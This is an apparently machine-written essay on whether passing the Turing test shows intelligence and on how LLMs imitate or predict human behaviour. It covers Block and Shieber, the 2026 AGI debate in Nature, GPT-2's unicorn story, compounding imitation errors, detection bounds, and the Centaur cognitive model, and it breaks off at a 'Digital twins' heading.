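Block himself raised the problem of the table's size. He assumed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He noted that the programmers could save much space by arranging the conversations as a branching tree with one stored reply to each remark. By his figures, the judge would type 50 of the 100 sentences, so the tree would need about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, which is also infeasible.

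### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that convincing conversation did prove intelligence. At a conference in 1978 he proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method whose demands do not grow exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Anything that met this added condition would have to use a better method than looking up answers. Block replied that Dennett had conceded the point, because the new condition concerns how the machine works inside and not just how it behaves.

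Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that a judge can detect a lookup table from the outside. A judge sees only a few replies and wants to know about all the others. Shieber compares this to throwing darts at random at a black board with a red patch. If 75 of 100 darts land on red, the patch very probably covers more than half the board. Similarly, suppose a judge picks k lines of questioning at random from all the possible ones, and the machine copes with three quarters of them. If the machine could cope with fewer than half of all possible lines, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 when k is 100 and about 1 in 10²⁷ when k is 1,000. The judge can therefore be nearly certain that the machine has a general ability, and a lookup table with a general ability must be enormous.

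Shieber then works out how large a table the universe could hold. He generously allows one bit of storage in every cube with sides of about 10⁻³⁵ metres, the scale at which storing anything would create a black hole. This comes to about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that covers every conversation in which the judge's side carries n bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, so this storage runs out when n is about 670. At one bit per character, 670 bits is about 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Doubling the storage adds just one bit to the conversation, and even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would cover only 800 words, so a mistake about the size of the universe makes little difference.

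Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit again, to about 27 seconds of conversation, by allowing for the time that signals need to cross the machine. A machine as big as the universe would take billions of years to fetch some of its replies. A machine with a radius of one mile that stored a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds.

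Block answers that his argument never required anyone to build the machine. We could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even without a full theory of life. Similarly, an imaginary machine that meets the definition of intelligence but plainly lacks intelligence is enough to refute the definition. Block added that the machine might be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that under current physics, any region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, whether or not matter is infinitely divisible.

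Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block asks what intelligence is and Shieber asks what we can conclude when a machine passes a Turing test. Conversing well is not the same thing as being intelligent, so passing the test doesn't make a machine intelligent by definition. But if a machine did well under long and varied questioning, we could be practically certain that it wasn't reading its answers from a list. We infer most things about the world from evidence short of logical proof, and it would be odd to demand more here.

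Shieber acknowledges that his conclusion is narrow. He rules out machines that have memorised every reply, but there may be other unintelligent ways to hold a conversation. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a fairly small tree with tricks like ELIZA's. Such a machine wouldn't have to be perfect, because real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) excludes this hybrid from the debate, requiring an exhaustive table with no "vaguely imagined set of tricks". This is fair for Block's thought experiment, because a complete table obviously works, while nobody has shown that the tricks would. But people who run real tests can't choose what sort of machine they face.

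Shieber's calculation also assumes that the judge samples from all possible questions, and he warns that a conversation restricted to topics the machine handles well provides no evidence about its general ability. Most games in San Diego included small talk, and fooling a judge through small talk is at best evidence that the machine is good at small talk.

The LLMs that passed those tests run on ordinary data-centre computers, so they cannot store a reply to every possible conversation and are not Blockheads. This doesn't prove that they think, since they might combine some general understanding with many shortcuts. Researchers have to find out by experiment how much they rely on each.

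### Machines that fail for not being human

The opposite complaint is that an intelligent machine could fail the test. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. The islanders test for flight by watching a candidate and a seagull on radar, and the candidate passes only if they can't tell which is which. Aeroplanes and bats both fail. French thought the Turing test was similarly narrow because it detects only human intelligence. A judge could expose almost any machine by asking about associations that people absorb without noticing, such as whether "Flugblogs" would make a good name for a breakfast cereal.

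French expected that a machine would need to have lived something like a human life to answer such questions well. This now looks less certain, since questions about human experience worked poorly for the San Diego judges. But the seagull argument doesn't depend on French's expectation. Shieber, who defends the test against Block, considers it uncontroversial that a machine could be intelligent without passing the test.

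In 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected to the Turing test's effect on AI research, writing that passing it "is not a sensible goal for Artificial Intelligence". The psychologist Gary Marcus quotes this line with approval in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. Researchers who want a machine to pass have to spend time making it imitate typing errors and plausible ignorance, which doesn't make it better at anything else.

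In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) makes this objection more specific. He argues that the test targets average intelligence, so a machine must make the mistakes that ordinary people make. Companies instead train chatbots to be correct and knowledgeable, which he calls "artificial smartness", so he thinks LLMs are unlikely to pass. He accepts that developers could train a model to make mistakes, but thinks it would be hard to find out which mistakes are normal and to collect examples of them.

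Kabbach was right about how the models behave by default, but making one seem average was much easier than he expected. GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with only a persona prompt and no new training. Kabbach also points out that the people in a Turing test try to act the way they think a normal person should, which may help explain how a machine could beat them at it.

### The dispute in *Nature*

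In early 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. (Leon Bergen, a linguist, is not the Bergen who ran the Turing tests.) According to *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post written in reply, they start from Turing's paper and argue that he would have been satisfied, because AI can do many of the clever things people do and the best systems aren't confined to one kind of problem. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent, provided we compare them fairly with people and don't favour human ways of doing things. That wording leaves open the possibility that a stricter standard would give a different answer.

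The blog post's author objects less to this answer than to the question, complaining that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as though the two were the same. AGI usually means a system that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can, but definitions vary, and some companies and economists define it by how much paid work a system could do. Someone could accept that current systems have a kind of general intelligence and still deny that they are AGI in that sense.

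Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus published a short reply in *Nature* and a longer one online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that LLMs are fluent, do well on many benchmarks, have solved some open problems in mathematics and are increasingly useful. They deny that this amounts to general intelligence, for two distinct reasons.

One argument is that the systems are unreliable outside the conditions in which people test them. Small changes to a task or to the wording of a prompt can make them fail, and they depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes. This claim is about behaviour, so anyone can check it by giving the systems unfamiliar problems. It describes the systems of early 2026, and it could be false of later models. The economic evidence they cite is weaker. It is an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than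 0.66 per cent over ten years, but this is a forecast, and businesses can be slow to use even a very capable system.

Their other reason, which is closer to Block's, is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes, so we can't infer from similar answers whether a machine can judge or generalise. As evidence they describe a study in which LLMs and people rated the reliability of news sources, often reaching the same verdicts by different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

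This difference is real, but it showed up in what the models wrote, and the researchers found it by looking at more of the models' behaviour than the final verdict. Block imagined a machine that would behave exactly like an intelligent being in every possible situation, and nobody thinks current LLMs do.

The definition of intelligence that Quattrociocchi and colleagues prefer also fits poorly with their argument about processes. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition concerns only results, so a system that met it would count as intelligent however it worked inside. The definition therefore supports their complaint about reliability but not the one about processes.

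Two of the same researchers had already made a broader argument about processes. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, accept that LLMs now "routinely clear the bar of the Turing Test". They argue that the models still have no beliefs, because a model only assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, picks one and repeats. In their view, larger models are better at sounding right but no closer to knowing what is true. They list seven ways in which people and LLMs differ, from perception to values.

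Some of their comparisons are unfair. They point out that a model reading a transcript may miss sarcasm because it can't hear the speaker's voice, but neither can a person reading the same transcript. A bigger problem is that picking the next word from a list of probabilities is only the last step, and it doesn't show whether the processing that produced those probabilities was very simple or very rich. Block could call his machine stupid because he had specified everything that went on inside it. Nobody can yet describe an LLM that completely, although researchers have begun to trace how models reach particular answers.

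Writing about the San Diego results, Marcus concedes that the systems that pass today are better than Eugene Goostman, but says the Turing test has always measured human gullibility. He notes that fooling some people for a few minutes is very different from fooling a trained judge for hours. He would rather see whether a machine could watch a television series and explain who is lying to whom. He bets that no system available when he was writing would come close to a person on a carefully built test of this kind. Nobody had fully built one, he says, and he thinks it might cost $25 million to $50 million.

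Chen and colleagues' critics therefore accept that machines can converse convincingly, and don't ask for machines that resemble people more closely. They disagree with Chen and colleagues mainly about how much unreliability is compatible with general intelligence. People also forget things, misread questions and fall for simple tricks, and we don't conclude that they can't think. But a person who can explain a method can usually apply it to a slightly different problem, and the critics doubt that this is true of LLMs.

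## GPT-2's unicorn story: why copying most human behaviour is not enough

LLMs' unreliability was easier to see in 2019, when a model could contradict itself in consecutive sentences, though many readers would still miss it. On 14 February that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included several samples of its writing. For the best known, the researchers typed an opening about the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in a remote Andean valley, and GPT-2 continued it as a news story.

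In the continuation, the scientist names the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, but in the next sentence they have four horns. Later, the story suggests that unicorns first arose when a human met a unicorn, which requires that a unicorn already existed.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen the samples by hand, that a good one usually took a few tries, and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. On topics common in its training text, such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. According to *In the wake of Ovid's unicorn*, the published unicorn story came after ten attempts, so readers were judging GPT-2 near its best.

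OpenAI also published results from tests with fixed answers, which showed the same weakness as the story. GPT-2 correctly supplied a missing common noun in a children's book 93 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on the wider passage, it was right only 63 per cent of the time, while people scored above 95 per cent.

### Readers on autopilot

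In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019), Sarah Constantin, a writer who had studied mathematics, described reading the samples. She noticed nothing wrong when she skimmed them, but when she read carefully she found absurdities in most of them, including a fantasy battle after which the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk. Some of her acquaintances found nothing odd even when they were looking for flaws. Her own attention depended on her interests, so a sample about Spanish history struck her as obvious nonsense, while one about video games, which bore her, looked fine. She concluded that GPT-2 could pass the Turing test against people on autopilot.

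Two years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had argued in *Better Babblers* (2017), which Constantin quotes, that people often talk this way too. After eighteen years of grading essays, he thought that the median student mostly learns which words go together. Such students can write a passable essay, but they usually fail exam questions where those associations suggest the wrong answer. Hanson calls talk that relies on these shallow patterns "babbling". He thinks it is enough for most polite conversation and for much of what pundits say about subjects they don't understand.

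If Hanson is right, a program could match much of human talk without deep understanding, because the people who produced that talk weren't using much understanding either. But his evidence is one teacher's impression, and a student who babbles about economics may still reason well about practical matters such as her rent.

Constantin went further and said she couldn't tell from casual conversation whether someone was intelligent. She had interviewed job applicants who all seemed bright, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem. Some readers replied that they could tell quite easily. She conceded that she had probably overestimated how common her experience was, and suggested that other people ask more probing questions than she does when she is trying to be friendly.

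Another, kinder explanation for why skimmers missed the extra horns is that readers mentally correct other people's slips all the time. Someone who notices a unicorn with four horns may just assume that the writer was careless.

Later models rarely make mistakes this crude, and a current LLM can write several pages about unicorns without changing the number of horns. Constantin also suspected that machine learning generally couldn't do explicit reasoning, which was true of GPT-2 but not of later models. Her point about the reader still holds. An evaluator who skims notices only the errors that are visible when skimming, so their approval is poor evidence that the text has no others. As models improve, the remaining errors become harder to find, and a careful reader today may miss as much as a careless reader did in 2019.

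### Four standards of imitation

"Behaving like a human" can mean several things, some much harder to achieve than others. Suppose a program writes messages in the name of your friend Anna. It could resemble her by any of these standards, from the weakest to the strongest:

- **Typical outputs.** The program sends the sort of message that Anna usually sends.
- **Rare outputs in their true proportion.** Anna loses her temper in about one message in 200, and so does the program.
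- **New situations.** Anna's employer suddenly goes bankrupt, and the program writes what she would have written, although she has never sent a message about anything similar.
- **A long course of action.** For a year the program keeps the promises Anna would have kept and breaks the ones she would have broken, and its plans develop as hers would have.

A program that gets Anna's typical messages right has copied most of her behaviour, since most of what she does is typical. But if you asked whether it behaves like Anna, you would probably have the harder standards in mind. Those standards matter if you are relying on the program to predict how she would react to a crisis.

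An evaluator can check typical outputs by reading a few messages. They need a large sample to check rare outputs, and they have to invent new situations to check how the model responds to them. A long course of action takes a long time to observe. A five-minute chat therefore mostly tests typical outputs, unless the judge asks something strange.

GPT-2's samples could not have matched people's rare outputs, because OpenAI generated the samples with top-k sampling, in which the program chooses each word only from a short list of the most likely ones. Leaving out unlikely words helps keep the text readable, since many of them would be mistakes, but it also rules out the unlikely words that people do sometimes write.

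### Small departures over many steps

Even a small chance of behaving unlike a person adds up over a long task. Suppose a program has a 1 per cent chance at each step of doing something no person would have done, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. The chance that it does so at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The chance per step would have to fall to about 1 in 2,000 to reduce this to 5 per cent.

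One odd step may be harmless, or even better than what a person would do, but it causes more trouble when it changes the steps that follow. During training, an LLM predicts each word of a text that somebody else wrote, so after a bad guess it continues from the real text. When it writes on its own, which is called free-running behaviour, it has to continue from its own earlier words. Once GPT-2 had given its unicorns both one horn and four, it was continuing a story unlike almost anything a person would have written, and its training had prepared it less well for that.

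Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, two roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). They considered a program that learns a task by copying an expert's choices, such as a driver's steering. Suppose the task has T steps, and in the situations that the expert encounters, the program makes the wrong choice with an average probability of ε. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is then at most Tε. Once it has left, it may be in situations that the expert never demonstrated, so in the worst case it does badly for the rest of the task, which is at most T steps. The expected number of extra bad steps is therefore at most

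T × Tε = T²ε

The errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, so a task twice as long can produce four times as much error. A good driver never drifts towards the ditch, so a program trained only on good driving has no examples of how to steer away from one.

For example, suppose the program makes a mistake at 1 step in 1,000, and a single mistake ruins that step and every later one. On average it will spoil about 5 steps of a 100-step task and about 19 steps of a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would spoil only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

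The bound is a worst case, and how close a program comes to it depends on how well it recovers from mistakes. If the program always gets back on course within u steps of a mistake, the number of extra bad steps is at most about uTε, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Here ε must be the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into. In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, published a training method called DAgger that makes recovery more likely. They let the program act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it had reached, added the answers to the training data and trained the program again. After several rounds, the training data included situations that the program's own mistakes had led to.

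Other people can also provide the correction. In a Turing test, the judge keeps sending new messages, and each one gives the machine fresh human text to respond to. A model that seems human during an hour of conversation might therefore still go astray when it works alone for an hour.

### What the best possible judge could detect

Whether AI output can be told apart from human output depends on the judge and the conditions, so it helps to work out how well the best possible judge could do with a given amount of evidence.

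Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether a judge will see a message from a person or from a model. For each possible message x, let P(x) be the probability that the person writes it and Q(x) the probability that the model does. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible messages. TV is 0 if the person and the model write every message with the same probability, and 1 if no message could come from both. The best possible judge knows all the probabilities and always names the source that was likelier to write the message. This judge is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)). The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, so this works out as

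accuracy = ½ + TV/2

If people make a slip in 10 per cent of their messages, and a model makes one in 5 per cent but is otherwise identical, then TV is 0.05. The best judge is right 52.5 per cent of the time from a single message, and an experiment would need roughly 3,000 judgements to distinguish that reliably from guessing. With 10 independent messages from the same source, the best judge is right about 62.5 per cent of the time, and with 100, about 83 per cent. The best judge of 100 messages counts the slips and says "human" if there are eight or more.

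Here too, the model gives itself away by being better than people, since it makes half as many slips.

Suppose a model reproduces 99 per cent of the messages a person might send, in the right proportions, but never sends any of the other 1 per cent. By the same calculation, a judge who sees one message can be right at most 50.5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 82 per cent if the judge sees 100 messages, because a real person would probably have sent at least one of the missing kind.

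No real judge knows all these probabilities, so people usually do worse than the formula allows. A judge who fails may have missed differences that exist, as Zhao and colleagues' participants did with GPT-5. Success is more informative, because TV must be at least 2 × accuracy − 1, whether the judge is a person or a program.

### Differences that people missed

In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues compared human judges with simple programs on the same kinds of material. They gave six tasks to 636 people and 37 AI systems. Three tasks used language: describing a photograph, naming the first word that a cue brings to mind, and chatting. The other three used vision: identifying the main colour of an image, naming three things visible in it, and giving the path that the eyes take across it. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges then decided whether a response came from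 a person or a machine.

Zhang and colleagues also trained support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two groups of labelled examples. For text, they first converted each answer into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. An earlier version of the study, by Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022), gives the classifiers' results on the vision tasks. The table averages accuracy on human and machine answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

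| Task | People | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a photograph | 57% | 78% |
| Word association | 53% | better than people |
| Conversation | 57% | 66% |
| Main colour | 58% | worse than people |
| Three things in an image | 58% | 81% |
| Eye movements | 57% | 80% |

The classifier that judged descriptions was not given the photographs, and the one that judged conversations received single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. By the formula above, the classifier's score on descriptions implies a TV of at least 0.55. People's score on the same task would imply only about 0.13, so they missed most of the available evidence.

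People and classifiers also responded to different things. A model called BlenderBot was the hardest for people to detect but the easiest for the classifier. When two machines chatted, judges took BlenderBot for a person 67 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they recognised real people talking to each other as human (64 per cent).

However, the comparison favours the classifiers, because they had learned from many labelled examples and most of the people had no practice. When Zhang and colleagues gave both only a few examples, people did better on descriptions, the classifier did better on word association, and they were about equal on conversation. Classifiers also did worse on models missing from their training data, though they still beat people on descriptions and word association and were only slightly worse on conversation. Most of the models in the study were also old and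 weak by current standards. The classifiers' results show that there were detectable differences, but not that software is always the better judge.

People did much better when they could choose the questions. In a live version of the test with GPT-3.5, judges identified the machine every time, partly because it sometimes answered personal or dangerous questions by saying it was an AI. When the researchers used a version of Llama 3 without its safeguards, judges made some mistakes, but they got better at detecting it as conversations grew longer.

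Zhang and colleagues found little relation between how human a system seemed and how well it scored on ordinary measures of performance. For example, of two models that describe photographs, GIT scored higher than BLIP on a standard measure of quality, but judges were more likely to think BLIP's descriptions came from a person.

### Models that imitate other models

*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) extends Turing's test to any two systems that exchange messages, so it need not involve people. System A passes against system B if B, acting as the judge, cannot reliably tell another copy of B from A pretending to be B. In Turing's game, humans are both the judges and the ones the machine imitates.

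The definition also allows a third system to be the judge, so A may pass with one judge and fail with another. A much stronger standard would use no judge and require A's replies to be statistically close to B's after every possible series of messages. Mitropolsky and colleagues point out that nobody could test this properly, because there are infinitely many such series. Any practical test of imitation therefore has to rely on a particular judge who asks particular questions.

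They tried the test on nine LLMs. When Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6, Claude's success rate as judge rose from 40 per cent with one turn of conversation to 90 per cent with three or more. When the roles were reversed, Gemini's rose from 20 per cent with one turn to between 70 and 80 per cent with three to five. (Rates below 50 per cent are worse than guessing, so the figures may count only games against an imitator, or there may have been few games.) Extra turns did not help Ministral 8B, a much smaller model that Gemini fooled nearly every time, apparently because it could not use the additional evidence.

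The researchers also let some models question a copy of their target before imitating it. One question was enough for Gemini to imitate Claude perfectly in the games with a fixed number of questions, but its imitation of Mistral Large got worse. After reading such cases, Mitropolsky and colleagues suspected that the imitator sometimes exaggerated whatever the copy had happened to do.

When the researchers combined each model's results as imitator and judge, the ranking broadly agreed with standard measures of ability. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding, but the judges in the two studies asked very different questions. In nearly two thirds of the games whose questions the researchers could classify, the model judge asked at least one question about mathematics, logic, facts or something similar. A weak model can't imitate a strong one if the judge asks it to solve a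 hard problem. Human judges mostly make small talk, which many weaker systems can manage.

### Can predicting people be harder than being one?

The discussion so far has covered how models fall short of humans. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about AI, argues that predicting human text, the task these models are trained on, is in some ways harder than being human. He thinks people confuse predicting a text with producing one when they assume that a model trained on human writing can never become more capable than the humans who wrote it.

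He imagines a web page that lists large numbers, each followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. The author could easily write the page by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model that processes text from left to right gets the product first, so to predict the primes it would have to factorise the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers on an ordinary computer. Everyday text raises similar problems. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to work out from the earlier sections what probably happened in the experiment, whereas the scientists only had to report it.

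Yudkowsky similarly argues that making a mistake takes no special ability, but predicting which mistakes you will make requires knowing you very well. An actress who could predict your mistakes could play you convincingly, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself.

This is a good argument against the idea that prediction can't take a model beyond human ability, but it doesn't show how capable any particular model is, which researchers still have to measure. A model can greatly improve its predictions by getting the easy words right, without ever learning to factorise anything. Human brains also spend much of their time predicting what they will see and hear, and we don't assume they have the ability that perfect prediction would require.

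The actress example also complicates the inference from human-like mistakes to a human-like mind. If a model misspells a word because its persona prompt calls for casual writing, the mistake shows very little about how well it can spell. GPT-2 probably gave its unicorns extra horns because it failed to keep track of the story, but a stronger model could write the same sentence on request.

A model can also predict people well without imitating them well. It may predict each of a person's choices accurately when it is given the real choices that came before, yet behave less and less like a person when it has to continue from its own. Psychologists have tested this directly with Centaur, a model trained on people's decisions in experiments.

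## Centaur and digital twins: predicting people without behaving like them

Most theories in psychology cover one kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people make choices, but not how they learn or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover far more with a single LLM called Centaur. They claim it can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment researchers can describe in ordinary language. The evidence is much stronger for prediction than for simulation.

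Binz and colleagues built Centaur using data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then every choice and its result. Then they fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had already learned from ordinary text, by training it further on these transcripts. The training scored only the model's predictions of participants' choices, so Centaur learned to predict what people did rather than how psychologists word their instructions.

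### Centaur against specialised models

The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. At each step, Centaur read a person's session up to that point and gave a probability to each possible next choice. Its score was −ln p, where p is the probability it had given to the choice the person made. If p is 0.8, the score is 0.22, and if p is 0.5, the score is 0.69, so lower scores are better.

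Centaur's rivals were Llama without the fine-tuning and 14 models that researchers had designed for particular kinds of task. One of these, the Rescorla–Wagner model, assumes that people keep an estimate of how good each option is and adjust it after every result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose α is 0.5 and a person's estimate for a slot machine is 0.5. If the machine pays out 1, the estimate rises to 0.75, and the model assigns a higher probability to the person choosing that machine next time.

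The table gives the average scores. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of options.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
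| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Its score for new participants corresponds to assigning a probability of about 0.64 to the choice the person made, a clear but not enormous improvement on the specialised models' 0.57.

The comparison also put the specialised models at somewhat of a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person by estimating her α, but Binz and colleagues used the same values for everybody. For the test with three slot machines, they used values fitted to an experiment with two. Centaur could adapt its predictions to each person based on her session so far.

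### Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose a woman plays a game with two slot machines. Machine A pays out more often for the first 50 turns, then machine B does. She picks A 55 times, realises that it has gone bad, and picks B for the remaining 45 turns. A rule that predicts she will repeat her previous choice is right for 98 of her last 99 choices and misses only the switch. But if the rule is used to play the game, it picks the same machine 100 times, so it never shows the switching that psychologists designed the game to study.

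*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example. The rule predicts well because the woman's real choices keep correcting it, but when it generates behaviour on its own, its errors can compound, as GPT-2's did in the unicorn story.

Binz and colleagues recognised that free-running behaviour was the harder test and tried it on three tasks. In one, Centaur had to guess players' choices in economic games. Like the people in the original study, it guessed human choices more accurately (64 per cent correct) than those of an artificial player (35 per cent). Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives 64 per cent as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments, but the figure comes from this one task.

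Another was the horizon task, in which a player makes four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. People are more willing to try the machine they know less about when they have six free choices, because they will have time to use what they learn. Centaur's average reward was 54.1 and people's was 52.8. Binz and colleagues counted these as equivalent because the difference was reliably less than 3 points. This margin is lenient, since 3 points is about the standard deviation of people's scores. They also reported that Centaur explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

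Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task and came to a different conclusion. They looked at how often players chose the better machine at each stage. People chose differently when they had one choice than when they had six, and they improved over the six choices. Centaur didn't show that difference or improve as much. Both groups may be right about the total reward, because very different sequences of choices can earn the same amount. They seem to disagree about exploration, although they measured it differently. Namazova and colleagues used the prompts from Centaur's training data and thank Binz for advice on evaluating the model, so they are unlikely to have used it wrongly.

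They also ran Centaur 32 times on the game in which the better machine changes. In some runs it kept picking the first machine long after the change, and in others it switched between the two, seemingly at random. Llama adapted more convincingly without any fine-tuning, even though Centaur had been better at prediction. But the choices the models had to predict came from a Rescorla–Wagner simulation, not from people. The result shows that a model that predicts better can behave worse when it makes its own choices, but it is only indirect evidence of how much Centaur's behaviour differs from a real person's.

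Centaur did worst on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. Players work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do. A specialised model was better both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them when making its own.

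### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur tasks that would expose a human limit. One of Centaur's apparent successes was predicting how well people repeat a list of digits. People can usually repeat about seven. When the researchers made the lists longer, Bowers (2025) reported, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It could also respond accurately in one millisecond when asked, which no person could do. O'Grady (2025), in a news report for *Science*, describes both results as reasons for critics to doubt that Centaur can explain human cognition.

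The memory result is unsurprising, because the whole list is in the prompt and an LLM can refer back to any part of it, whereas a person has to hold the digits in mind. A list of 256 digits is also short compared with Centaur's training transcripts, which ran to about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). But Binz and colleagues had claimed that Centaur could simulate any experiment expressible in words, and this one is easy to describe.

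Binz and colleagues based the reaction-time result on Centaur's uncertainty about each choice, not on asking it how fast it would respond. People tend to take longer when a choice is less predictable, and Centaur's uncertainty tracked their response times better than rival models' uncertainty did. A model can be useful in this indirect way and still accept an absurd instruction about speed, because it has no body to limit how fast it responds.

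*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a preprint by Bowers and colleagues, also argues that predicting behaviour successfully doesn't explain it. Even if Centaur behaved exactly like a person, they say, it would be unclear what psychologists had learned about the mind. Namazova and colleagues think an opaque simulation of people could still be useful. They compare it to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and is enormously useful to chemists without modelling how proteins fold. But they say the simulation would first have to behave like people.

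### Taking the instructions away

A person who gets no instructions, or the wrong ones, behaves differently in an experiment. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether the same was true of Centaur's predictions. They chose the four tasks on which it had captured human behaviour best and changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did.
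- They removed everything except the person's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur's predictions became significantly worse with each change, so it had made some use of the missing text. But without the instructions, or with the order to output J, it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. With only a list of past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

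The result with the bare list of choices is good evidence that such patterns explain part of Centaur's success, as in the slot-machine example, where repeating the last choice predicts nearly everything. The result with the instruction to output J is weaker evidence. Centaur had to predict what a person did next, and the record it was given showed someone who wasn't pressing J every time. A sensible human forecaster would ignore the instruction too. A better test would be to give Centaur the instruction at the start of a free-running session and see whether it outputs only J.

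Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether Centaur's fine-tuning was necessary. They gave other LLMs a description of the two-step task, a standard experiment on learning and planning, and measured how well they predicted people. These models came close to Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Binz and colleagues had also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans better than Llama's did, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high agreement with brain scans in models without the fine-tuning too. A close fit therefore can't show that Centaur works like a mind, an objection that Quattrociocchi and colleagues raised about LLMs in general.

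### Human-like tests with no humans in them

Repeating 256 digits would be an excellent result on an ordinary memory test, and it counts against Centaur only because the model was meant to resemble people, including their mistakes. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people do, from human-like performance, which means having similar errors, doubts and disagreements. They complain that many benchmarks that supposedly measure human-like performance contain no data from people, only a single "correct" answer for each question.

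To see how much this matters, they took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's responses matched the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was 88 per cent on simple ethical questions but only 45 per cent on whether a remark was supportive, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average.

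A model that scored 100 per cent on that benchmark would therefore differ from most people. Participants answered by moving sliders instead of picking an option, which may explain some of the disagreement, and each question got only about ten responses. Still, a result below chance suggests that something is wrong with the labels. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the full spread of human answers, except in subjects such as mathematics, where copying people's mistakes would usually be pointless.

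### Digital twins

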